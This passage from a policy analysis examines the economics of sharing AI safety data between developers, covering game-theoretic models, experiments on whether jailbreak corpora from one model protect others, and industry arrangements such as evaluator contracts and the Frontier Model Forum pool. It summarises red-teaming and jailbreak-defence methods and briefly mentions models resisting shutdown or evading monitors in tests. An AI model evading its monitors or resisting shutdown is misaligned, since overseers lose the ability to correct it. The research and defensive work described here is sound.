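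Security can still rise when sharing leads firms to spend less. Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 without sharing, and that with sharing, half of what each spends also protects the other. If both cut their spending to 8, each has protection worth 8 + 4 = 12, which is more than the original 10, but if both cut it to 6, each has only 6 + 3 = 9. According to Gordon and colleagues, whether security rises or falls depends on how easily a partner's spending can replace a firm's own. Sharing makes any given level of security cost less, so both firms can gain from it.

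Each firm would gain even more by using its partner's information and sending little in return. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will free-ride and spend too little on security unless they have a further incentive. The same problem arises under a legal duty to share, because a firm can comply half-heartedly.

The model assumes that a breach at one firm does not win customers for the other. The paper acknowledges that if it did, a firm would have another reason to withhold information. The model is therefore too optimistic about sharing between developers in fierce competition, who can win a rival's customers by being safer.

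Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, include competition for customers and find that sharing can lead firms to spend more. Two firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. These choices change demand for firm 1's product by

t₁ − αt₂ + d·t₂·s₂ − g.

Here t₁ and t₂ are the firms' security spending, and s₂ is the share of its information that firm 2 discloses, from 0 to 1. The term αt₂ is the demand firm 1 loses because its rival looks safer. The term d·t₂·s₂ is the demand it gains because customers trust it more when its rival helps it. The last term, g, is firm 1's loss from customers finding out about its breaches through a leak.

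When one firm shares information, demand for its rival's product rises. The rival raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. A firm's information is more useful if the firm has spent more on security, so spending makes sharing more profitable. More spending or sharing by one firm then encourages the other to do more of both, as long as a firm does not lose too many customers when its rival spends more. The firms never share everything, because the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the gain.

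In this model, firms share more when their products are similar, because they gain more from avoiding a price war. Tsoy and Konstantinov, by contrast, find that similar products discourage sharing, because in their model a company's data lowers its rival's production costs. Gal-Or and Ghose get a similar result if shared information lowers a rival's cost per sale, since the rival then cuts its prices and free riding can return. If cooperation deterred customers instead of reassuring them, the firms would share nothing.

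How customers react determines which model fits AI developers. A business may trust AI models more if developers exchange jailbreaks, or it may choose the developer with the best record. Neither paper tests its model with data from real firms. Leaks are also a concern. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that cut ties in 2003 with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. The company claimed that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

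### Research that benefits competitors

Free riding is also why Chan and colleagues expect developers to underinvest in safety data. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar argument about safety research. It mainly produces ideas and algorithms, which spread to competitors more easily than machines or buildings do, and exploratory work costs a lot before it produces anything. Trout thinks the argument applies less to small improvements in established training methods. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but this does not show that spillovers cause any shortfall.

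However, benefits spill over only if other developers get the knowledge. A developer that can keep its red-team corpus secret has a good reason to build one, but its rivals' users remain exposed. A duty to share would protect those users if the developer still built the corpus.

### A corpus that somebody has to build

The example of developers A and B can include this decision. Under fierce competition, each earned 10 if neither had the corpus and 10.5 if both did. If only one had it, that developer earned 15 and its rival earned 7. Suppose the corpus does not exist yet and only A can build it, at a cost of 3.

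With no duty to share, A builds the corpus and earns 15 − 3 = 12, more than the 10 it would earn without building it. A keeps the corpus to itself because B would not pay enough to make up for A's lost advantage. If a law requires A to share the corpus free, A would earn only 10.5 − 3 = 7.5 by building it, so it does not. If the law instead lets A charge B a fee of 3, A earns 10.5 and B earns 7.5. A builds the corpus and both developers use it.

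| Rule | What A does | A's profit | B's profit | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Builds the corpus and keeps it | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Duty to share free | Does not build it | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Duty to share for a fee of 3 | Builds and shares it | 10.5 | 7.5 | 2 |

Developer A builds the corpus if 10.5 − 3 plus the fee is at least 10, so the fee must be at least 2.5. Developer B earns 7 without the corpus, so it will pay at most 10.5 − 7 = 3.5. Any fee from 2.5 to 3.5 therefore satisfies both developers.

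A fee of 1.5, which splits the building cost equally, is too low. A gives up its advantage over B as well as the money it spends, so B has to bear most of the cost. Setting the fee too low does more harm than setting it too high. If the fee is below 2.5, nobody has the corpus and harm is 8. If it is above 3.5, B refuses to buy, A keeps the corpus, and harm is 5, the same as with no duty.

B has reason to support a duty to share data for free, even though the duty leaves B's own model less safe. B earns 10 if the duty stops A from building the corpus, but only 7.5 if B has to buy access. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating smaller developers' demand for free data as evidence that it would make their models safer.

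The workable range depends on how much the corpus costs to build. The table gives the harm to outsiders at different costs.

| Cost to build | No duty | Free sharing | Sharing at the highest fee B will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| More than 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Requiring developers to share safety data for free works when the data cost almost nothing to produce. If the data are expensive to produce, a duty to share can do more harm than having no duty, even when developers can charge a fee.

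Failed searches narrow the range further. With no duty to share, A would still try to build a corpus if it had only a 70 per cent chance of producing a useful one, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 10.5. Under a duty to share, A would need a fee of about 3.8 for a successful corpus to cover the failures, but B will pay only 3.5.

A duty to share for free looks even worse when competition is milder. If each developer earned 12 when both had the corpus, A would build it and sell B a copy without any duty, and harm would be 2. If A had to share the corpus for free, it would earn 12 − 3 = 9, less than the 10 it earns by doing nothing. A would therefore not build the corpus, which both developers would have had without the duty.

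The case for a duty is weaker still if B can build an equally good corpus for 3. Under fierce competition, each developer is then better off building one whatever the other does, so both do. Harm falls to 2 without a duty, although the developers together spend 6 on what could have cost 3. A duty to share for a fee would avoid that duplication, while a duty to share for free would again mean that neither builds a corpus. The argument for compulsory access is therefore strongest for data that only one developer can collect.

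### Records that arise anyway

Incident records are often in this category. But the logs behind them exist as soon as people use the model, so a duty to share those logs cannot remove the reason to create them in the same way.

Krämer and Shekhar, in *Regulating Data on Digital Platforms*, summarise a model in which a platform has a monopoly in one market, such as internet search, and uses the data its users generate there to compete with a rival in another, such as maps. If the platform must share these data, it has less reason to improve its search service, because its rival gets some of the benefit. The rival has more reason to improve its maps. Society can gain overall, although users of the search service may lose.

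A rival can use search data more or less as they come, but somebody has to notice a safety incident in the logs and find its cause. A duty to disclose incidents may therefore lead developers to keep fewer logs or investigate less. Suppose an investigation costs a developer 1 and fixing the flaw saves it 2, so it investigates. If it must also report what it finds, and the report costs it 1.5 in bad publicity and legal risk, investigating leaves it 0.5 worse off and it stops looking.

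This applies even if the report goes only to a regulator. A regulator could punish companies that fail to report, but it first has to know what they knew. *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a law that requires firms to report security breaches to an authority, which then advises other firms. Audits can find an unreported breach, but they cannot show whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. If the regulator punishes only proven concealment, firms have a reason not to look for breaches. If it punishes every unreported breach, it also punishes firms that made an honest effort to find breaches and missed one. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set a penalty that makes the law worthwhile, even if the reports are very effective at reducing losses.

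Polinsky and Shavell are more optimistic about enforcement. They assume the state can sometimes find out whether a firm has information, because courts can demand documents and question people under oath. These powers would help against a developer that writes a report and hides it, but much less against one that deletes its logs after a week or never asks its engineers to look for a cause. Rules on what developers must log and how long they must keep the logs would make concealment easier to detect.

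### Remedies

Paid access works best for data that is expensive to produce, but somebody has to set the fee. A regulator would need to know roughly what the corpus cost to build and how much A loses by sharing it, and A has an incentive to exaggerate both. The fee range in the example is only 1 wide. A fee is less useful for incident records, since the developer may care more about a lawsuit than about the fee.

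A law could require developers to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell say that a disclosure duty would clearly be right if the government could perfectly regulate testing, because firms could not respond by testing less. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and did not require tests of how long the cables last. Similarly, an AI regulator could more easily require tests for known jailbreaks than for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

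A testing duty can also be unfair to the most capable developer. If the law ordered A to build the corpus and share it free, harm would fall to 2, but A would earn 7.5 and B 10.5. A might then avoid having a red team good enough to receive such an order. Tsoy's economic model covers an AI provider and the businesses that use its AI, and it assumes perfect enforcement of safety standards. In this model, minimum standards never reduce total investment in safety as long as the provider stays in the market, but very strict standards could make the provider leave or the businesses stop using AI.

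Protection from penalties suits incident records. In the investigation example, the developer starts looking again if protection reduces its loss from reporting from 1.5 to below 1. A safe harbour that covered only the report would leave the developer liable for the incident. One that also covered the incident would weaken the incentive to prevent the next one. Legal protection also does not reduce commercial losses. Under fierce competition, A would still lose 4.5 by giving B its corpus.

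Liability for harm to outsiders could make the developers want to share. Suppose each developer pays for the harm its model causes, which is 4 without the corpus and 1 with it. If A builds the corpus and keeps it, A has 14 and B has 3, before subtracting A's building cost of 3. If A shares it, each has 9.5. Sharing reduces A's earnings by 4.5 and raises B's by 6.5, so both gain if B pays A a price between those amounts. Even if A had to share for free, it would still build the corpus, because it would earn 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, compared with 6 if it didn't build.

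That result assumes that damages do not affect prices. If damages are part of the cost of each sale, as in Tsoy's model, heavier penalties also increase the value of having a safer product than a rival. For penalties to work, courts must also be able to trace the harm to a developer, and the developer must be able to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

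Public funding avoids most of these conditions. Under a duty to share free, a grant of 2.5 would get A to build the corpus. With no duty, A could earn 12 by keeping the corpus to itself, so a funder would need to pay 4.5 for B to have it free. Such spending can be justified even for corpora that no developer would build on its own. Giving both developers the corpus raises their joint profit by 1 and cuts harm by 6, so it benefits society if the corpus costs less than 7 to build. Deciding what to fund is difficult because the developers know more than a public body about where their models fail. Tsoy finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, and suggests that taxes on the companies could partly fund the subsidies.

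Trout supports public grants for exploratory research, but also proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents through a mutual insurer that they would own together. The insurer would pay for safety research for all of them, so no developer could leave the cost to the others. He points to the US nuclear industry, which, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, set up an institute to inspect plants and collect good practice. Plant operators must belong to the institute to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and the inspections affect their premiums.

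Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the paper. He expects an insurer to support research on controlling AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, because these affect the claims it might have to pay. It would have little reason to fund speculative ways of building safer AI that are unrelated to its members' current products.

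## Experiments on whether one developer's data makes another's model safer

The example of developers A and B rests on the assumption that a red-team corpus makes both developers' models safer, regardless of which developer built it. Voluntary supply and compulsory sharing both rely on an assumption of this kind, because B would gain little from A's corpus if it covered only weaknesses peculiar to A's model. Researchers can test the assumption by collecting attacks on one model, training another model on them and counting how many still succeed against the second model.

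### From one company's model to another's

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, trained a language model to attack a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, rewarding it whenever a classifier judged the small model's answer harmful. Automated attackers tend to find one weakness and then repeat the same attack in slightly different words. The researchers therefore periodically trained the small model to refuse the attacks found so far, then started again with a new attacker that had to find other weaknesses. They collected 1,024 prompts this way, paired each with a refusal, and used the pairs to further train nine other models: three larger Qwen models, three of Meta's Llama models and three of Google's Gemma models.

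All nine then blocked between 97 and 99 per cent of the test attacks. Yun and colleagues compared these results with those from corpora of the same size made by five other methods, which mostly produced less varied prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that some of the models blocked after training on three of the corpora.

| Corpus | Small Qwen (source of the attacks) | Qwen 14B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 27B |
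|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a bonus for novelty | 88.5 | 73.1 | 46.8 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Attacker that samples several kinds of attack | 89.3 | 61.9 | 56.2 | 99.7 | 88.7 |
| *Active Attacks* | 99.3 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

The first two corpora worked about equally well on the small Qwen model, but their effect on other companies' models ranged from poor to excellent. Therefore, a holder that has tested a corpus only on its own model cannot tell a buyer much about how well it will work on the buyer's model.

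The gain is uncertain because Yun and colleagues did not report how the nine models did in this test before tuning, and some may already have scored high. The smallest Gemma model blocked 85 per cent of the attacks even after training on one of the weakest corpora. With the same method, it blocked only 44 per cent in a separate test, where the attackers had practised on Gemma itself. Some of the test attacks also came from the method that had produced the best corpus. The researchers checked that the small Qwen model kept its general abilities, but they did not measure how often any model refused harmless requests.

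### Attacks that are not in the data

A corpus may make another company's model safer against one kind of attack but fail against another. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on two corpora of conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages. One was an older public dataset. The other contained 14,000 conversations the researchers had generated with their own attack system, with the harmful answers replaced by refusals. For comparison, they also trained a version of each model on ordinary instructions only.

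With the Qwen model, each corpus protected mainly against its own style of attack. The older corpus cut the older attack's success rate from 21 to 9 per cent, but the newer attack's only from 79 to 77 per cent. The newer corpus cut the newer attack's success rate to 41 per cent, but the older attack's only to 18 per cent. The Llama model benefited more widely from the newer corpus, which cut the older attack's success rate from 44 to 19 per cent. In one place, Rahman and colleagues report that the newer attack succeeded against this model 23 per cent of the time, but they give a rate of 52 per cent when the attacker could make more attempts.

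Neither corpus helped much against attacks that fit into a single message. On one such test, the newer corpus lowered the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 26 to 24 per cent and raised the Qwen model's from 27 to 29.

The side effects also differed by model. On XSTest, a set of prompts for checking whether a model refuses the right requests, the newer corpus raised the Llama model's error rate from 24 to 28 per cent and lowered the Qwen model's from 35 to 28. These totals do not separate wrongful refusals from other errors. The older corpus cut the Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 70 to 33 per cent but barely affected the Llama model's. A developer using a rival's corpus therefore has to check how the data affect its own model, even if it can copy the corpus for free.

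Two other experiments suggest that variety matters. In *AutoRed* (2025), a Llama model tuned on 2,000 machine-written attack prompts improved markedly on test prompts in a similar style. *CHASE* (2026) reports that training on attacks a model had discovered for itself gave broader protection than training on attacks built on fixed templates. The tuned model still answered factual questions, but it had learned from the attacks to refuse requests because they were framed in certain ways. A model trained on another developer's data may pick up such shortcuts along with the protection.

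The most detailed evidence on new kinds of attack comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed a guardrail, or misuse classifier, that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor. The paper describes six updates between April and June 2026, each prompted by a threat that had got past the guardrail. Sangfor's staff supplied at least 30 examples of the threat, and language models from several developers expanded them into about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples.

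The table gives the guardrail's F1 score, out of 100, for each threat. The score falls when the guardrail misses an attack or blocks a harmless request.

| Threat | Original guardrail | Just before training on this threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in an archaic style | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
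| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Requests framed as role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, data on earlier threats raised the score by about 7 points on average, and data on the threat itself then added about 36. But protection carried over within a type, since the final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks that other researchers devised using the same disguises.

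Wrongful blocking also fell. The original guardrail blocked 67 per cent of harmless role-play requests, while the updated one blocked about 2 per cent and still caught nearly all the harmful ones. On gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43 to 99 per cent, and the share of harmless ones blocked fell from 18 to 1.5 per cent. Half of each batch consisted of harmless requests, and when the threat was a new topic, most of these resembled the harmful ones. A holder that shares only its attacks omits these harmless examples, which teach a classifier what to allow.

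Ming and colleagues also tested eight freely available guardrails from other developers. Many did badly on the same threats, and none scored above about 27 on false claims about territory. Sangfor's data might help these guardrails, but the researchers did not train them on it. Some of the low scores may also reflect different rules about what to block rather than gaps in their training. A developer outside China may not want its model to block the same statements about territory, in which case those records are not safety data for that developer.

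### How many examples a recipient needs

A recipient may need very few examples of each type of attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used a classifier made by Meta to screen requests to three models, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They gave the classifier one successful example of each of up to six types, together with variants written by another language model. The success rate fell by 99.6 per cent on average for those types, and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions that the classifier had not been given.

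Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues had set the classifier's threshold to hold the refusal rate steady and had trained the classifier on harmless requests from the same collection they used for the test. The refusal rate might be higher for other users' requests. The classifier also learned from attacks on the model it was protecting, so the experiment shows how much a single example can help protect the same model, but doesn't test whether one developer's example helps protect another's model.

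Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the generated variants. Attacks of both kinds succeeded 12 per cent of the time on average without variants, and about 1.3 per cent of the time with up to 1,000 variants per type. A developer can produce the variants itself once it has the first example.

Ming and colleagues also found that adding more data of the same type soon stops helping. Training on 2,740 of the 4,000 gambling samples gave a score of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for all 4,000. The 2,740 included every sample that the existing guardrail got wrong or classified with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. A different selection of 2,980 samples scored only 94.0, so the choice of samples mattered more than their number. In *Active Attacks*, the variety of the prompts stopped growing after about five rounds of attack and repair.

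A second recipient therefore gains far more from the first example of an unfamiliar attack than from the thousandth example of a familiar one. Sharing a handful of examples could give a rival most of the protection with little burden on either side. But a seller who offers even one free sample prompt of each attack type may give away most of the value of its data.

The second recipient might also not need the holder's help. Yun and colleagues trained their attackers against the small Qwen model with about a day of computing. A duty to share adds little where rivals can train their own. Sangfor's examples are harder to replace, since several of its threats were found only in customers' traffic.

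### How quickly a corpus ages

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how a jailbreak detector's performance declines as it ages. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4 to 0.3 per cent, at a threshold that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand.

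On these figures, a developer that received a nine-month-old corpus would still catch most attacks, and could keep up with gradual change by retraining on its own traffic. But real attacks may change faster. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing repeatedly on 76 published prompts, favoring those with more votes on a website, so popular old prompts kept coming back. They also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector, and they acknowledge that this kind of retraining fails when a completely new method appears.

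Sangfor's experience looks much less reassuring, since it had 15 threats to add in about two months. Its automated process handled 14, and human staff handled the last, an attack in a language with little training data. The two findings are compatible because Piet and colleagues measured the share of all jailbreaks that a detector missed, while Ming and colleagues counted only threats that had already got through. A few new attacks can do most of the damage even when most attacks in circulation are familiar.

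A classifier can miss harmful requests that are disguised in an unfamiliar way, even if its training data is recent. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one of Meta's guardrails blocked 72 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50, 20 and 12 per cent of requests in three disguises that were new to it.

Publishing safety data can also make every developer's guardrail look safer than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrails' accuracy on public test sets with their accuracy on newly written prompts. It was 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts, possibly because some guardrails had been trained on the public tests.

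Attack data that arrives late is still useful against attacks that remain in circulation, but much less useful for spotting the newest threats. For new threats, a few examples this week help more than a complete archive next year. Sangfor's system turned its examples into an updated guardrail in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. If a rival could work that fast, most of its delay would come from waiting for the data's holder or a regulator to send the examples.

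### From blocked attacks to less harm

In all of these experiments, researchers measured how models responded to test prompts, usually with another model as the judge, and did not observe actual harm to people. A blocked answer prevents harm only if the person asking would have misused it and could not get it elsewhere. A test set may also count an insult and a useful step towards a weapon equally, so the total number of harmful answers could fall sharply without any reduction in the most dangerous ones.

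The models trained on the shared corpora were also fairly small. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading developer's flagship model in 2026. Peng and colleagues protected GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, but they used a separate classifier and left the model itself unchanged.

The experiments also don't compare legal regimes. The researchers already had the data and gave it directly to the models, so the experiments don't test whether a holder would sell its data, whether a duty to share would discourage it from collecting the data, or whether a rival would use it. The results bear on how much a corpus could help once a developer has it, which matters equally whether the data is sold, pooled or shared under a legal duty.

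### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an AI race played by human subjects. An experiment of this kind could test whether competitors share data, but this one gave participants nothing to share. The 338 participants played online in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

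The company in front at the end won a prize, but if it had chosen Unsafe in any round, it might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often, as did participants whose opponent had just chosen it.

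The finding about lagging is the weaker of the two. When both players had just chosen Safe, the link between position and the next choice was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident can hurt people outside the race. Participants could choose only how fast to go, so the experiment cannot show whether a leader would have given safety data to a lagging rival, or whether the rival would have slowed down to use the data.

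## What developers sell, pool and publish by choice

Unlike the players in that race, AI developers have safety data to share, and they have shared some of it without being legally required to. They have bought tests from the same suppliers, exchanged warnings through an industry body, published collections of attacks and tested each other's models. Most of these dealings are under confidential terms, so outsiders know more about what the companies announced than about how much data they shared.

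### Paid testing and its terms

Bug-bounty rewards are the closest thing to a public price for safety data. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards on dangerous biology. The rewards came with non-disclosure agreements, which gave the developer paying for a jailbreak almost exclusive possession of it.

The prices of professional red-teaming are mostly secret, as are the contract terms that would determine whether a vendor may sell the same attacks twice. Such terms include who owns the prompts and the model's answers, and whether the vendor may try an attack that worked on one client's model on another client's. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a vendor is selling one corpus to several competitors or has promised each of them not to.

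In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit "embedded" evaluators, outside testers of their models who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies feared these evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. According to one Reuters source, the measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

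Such a bar would make the evaluator's services exclusive during the engagement, as Dubus and Sand-Zantman's model would predict. An evaluator who had just seen how one developer's AI model evades its monitors could not immediately check a rival's model for the same behaviour.

Existing contracts limit what evaluators may publish. Reuters saw one that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said its previous evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it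 made major redactions.

These statements all concern reports. A report that a model resisted shutdown in a certain kind of test would warn a competitor, but the competitor's engineers would also want the prompts and transcripts. Neither company has said whether an evaluator may share them.

Some evaluators work for competing developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, documented an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and then began investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending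 on what each evaluation requires. METR's staff will therefore know a good deal about failures at two competitors and can apply that experience to both, even if the contracts keep the records separate.

Developers can set up such work very differently, as the arrangements with Goodfire and Accenture show. Goodfire will study OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a developer should do this work. An evaluator with that much business at stake also has less reason to insist on telling competitors what it found. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest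 at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but those budgets cover the whole field and don't show what an evaluation costs.

### When a rival bought into the supplier

Scale AI's recent history is a test of whether rivals will share a supplier that one of them partly owns. Scale sold labelled training data and red-teaming to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and others. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Within days Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, made plans to switch to other suppliers. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, though it said it had begun winding down the work before the deal. In July Scale laid off about 14 per cent of its staff.

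Scale promised not to share its customers' data with Meta, but a customer's orders are revealing even if the data stay private. A developer that orders 50,000 examples of one type of dangerous request shows the supplier where its model is weak.

The case is good evidence that developers avoid a supplier that a competitor partly owns, but much weaker evidence that they refuse to share a supplier at all. The same companies had shared Scale as a supplier for years, and the vendors that stood to gain from its troubles, such as Surge AI, also served several of them. The problem seems to have been a rival's ownership, which suggests that an independent testing company could keep competing clients.

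Sharing a supplier is also different from sharing data. Scale largely produced data to order, and each customer wanted its own, so the customers shared a workforce and a set of methods. The testing company in the example of developers A and B instead owns a finished corpus and sells copies of it. There is little public evidence of anyone selling data this way to leading developers, either because the trade is rare or because contracts keep it secret.

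### The Frontier Model Forum's pool

The best-known pool has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement in March 2025, after their lawyers and specialists had spent about a year deciding what they could exchange. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) mentions earlier trials, in which the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people who had misused its models.

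The agreement covers three categories of information, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The table's categories and examples are the Forum's, and its last column is an inference from them.

| Category | Examples | What a record may reveal about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data | Where its model fails |
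| Threats | Attackers, their methods and technical traces of them | Who is attacking it, but little about its model |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | What its model can do |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training models to be safer, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in a member's own systems. The training clause allows members to generate synthetic data to close known safety gaps. A member can therefore apply Peng and colleagues' method to a rival's jailbreaks, producing hundreds of variants from a few examples and training on them.

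The limit on use is hard to enforce for the third category. A team that learns a competitor's model can find software flaws unaided cannot forget this when planning its own products. The Forum has not published the agreement, and it does not explain in its public descriptions how members would detect or punish misuse.

Those descriptions also don't mention a minimum contribution. The agreement lets members choose how much to share. It has no apparent counterpart to Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule or Colin-Mourre and colleagues' contract against hiding records. A Forum member could apparently read everything its rivals send and offer only one outdated jailbreak in return. But because the Forum has only six members, who deal with each other continually, the others would probably notice, and that may be enough to discourage it.

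In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The word "repositories" indicates that competitors have shared whole collections of attacks, rather than just occasional warnings.

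That is more sharing than the two-developer example predicts when competition is fierce. The narrow scope may explain it, because members exchange only the records that lose them the fewest customers, much like the partial sharing in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model. The members are also all large companies, so their data holdings may be similar enough to meet Tsoy and Konstantinov's condition for merging data.

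It is unclear how much the pool has improved safety, because the Forum's claim of concrete improvements comes with no examples and no count of the flaws repaired or the members that contributed. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a hearing in June that the Forum maintained a private channel, and referred to the February update for details, but that update has no figures either. The claim may well be true, but its only source is an organisation that its members founded and control.

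*Whisper Leak* names the companies that added defences and gives the month each did so, which shows how much more a holder can disclose without endangering anyone. Two of those companies, Mistral AI and xAI, were not members of the Forum, so a holder can warn a competitor without a pool.

Otherwise, only members benefit from the pool. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on this. A smaller company with fewer testers might learn the most from the repositories but have the least to contribute. Such a company resembles the excluded firm in Tang and colleagues' model.

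### Sharing against copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies had also begun to share information through the Forum to detect attempts to distill their models and identify who was behind them. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually to get similar abilities at much lower cost. It is normal practice within a company, but the three accuse Chinese developers of doing it to their models in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

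The companies have commercial reasons to cooperate against imitators. Suppose an imitator takes business worth 2 from each of developers A and B, and each can halve its loss if they compare records of suspicious accounts. Each gains 1, and neither takes a customer from the other. They would exchange the records without payment, even under the fierce competition that keeps A from sharing its red-team corpus.

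Developers also lose little by sharing the records. A list of accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests reveals something about whoever is copying a model but very little about the model itself, whereas a jailbreak reveals a fault in the sender's own product.

A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and the companies warn that such a model could help someone create a pathogen. But Hindustan Times notes that they had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation. Money is also at stake. According to an anonymous source, US officials estimate the lost profit at billions of dollars a year. The episode is therefore better evidence that rivals will cooperate against a common competitor than that they will cooperate for safety.

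Even so, the sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed. If that uncertainty limits an exchange that benefits every participant, it probably also limits exchanges that benefit them less.

The Forum has published no figures for either of its two uses, so their results are hard to compare. The companies needed a year of legal work before the 2025 agreement, but the exchange on distillation took less time to arrange because it could use an organisation and confidential channels that already existed. A pool that developers build for safety can become useful for business, which might help it last. The business use could also draw staff away from safety work if tracing those who copy models earns more than exchanging jailbreaks.

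### Open releases and competitions

Published safety data is available to every competitor, including those excluded from every data pool. In 2022, before it had a product on the market, Anthropic released one of the first large red-team datasets. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes its 38,961 attempts by paid workers to make experimental models misbehave. The licence lets anyone use the data, including competitors. Anthropic gave away little by publishing the data, because the attacks were simple and the models were not for sale.

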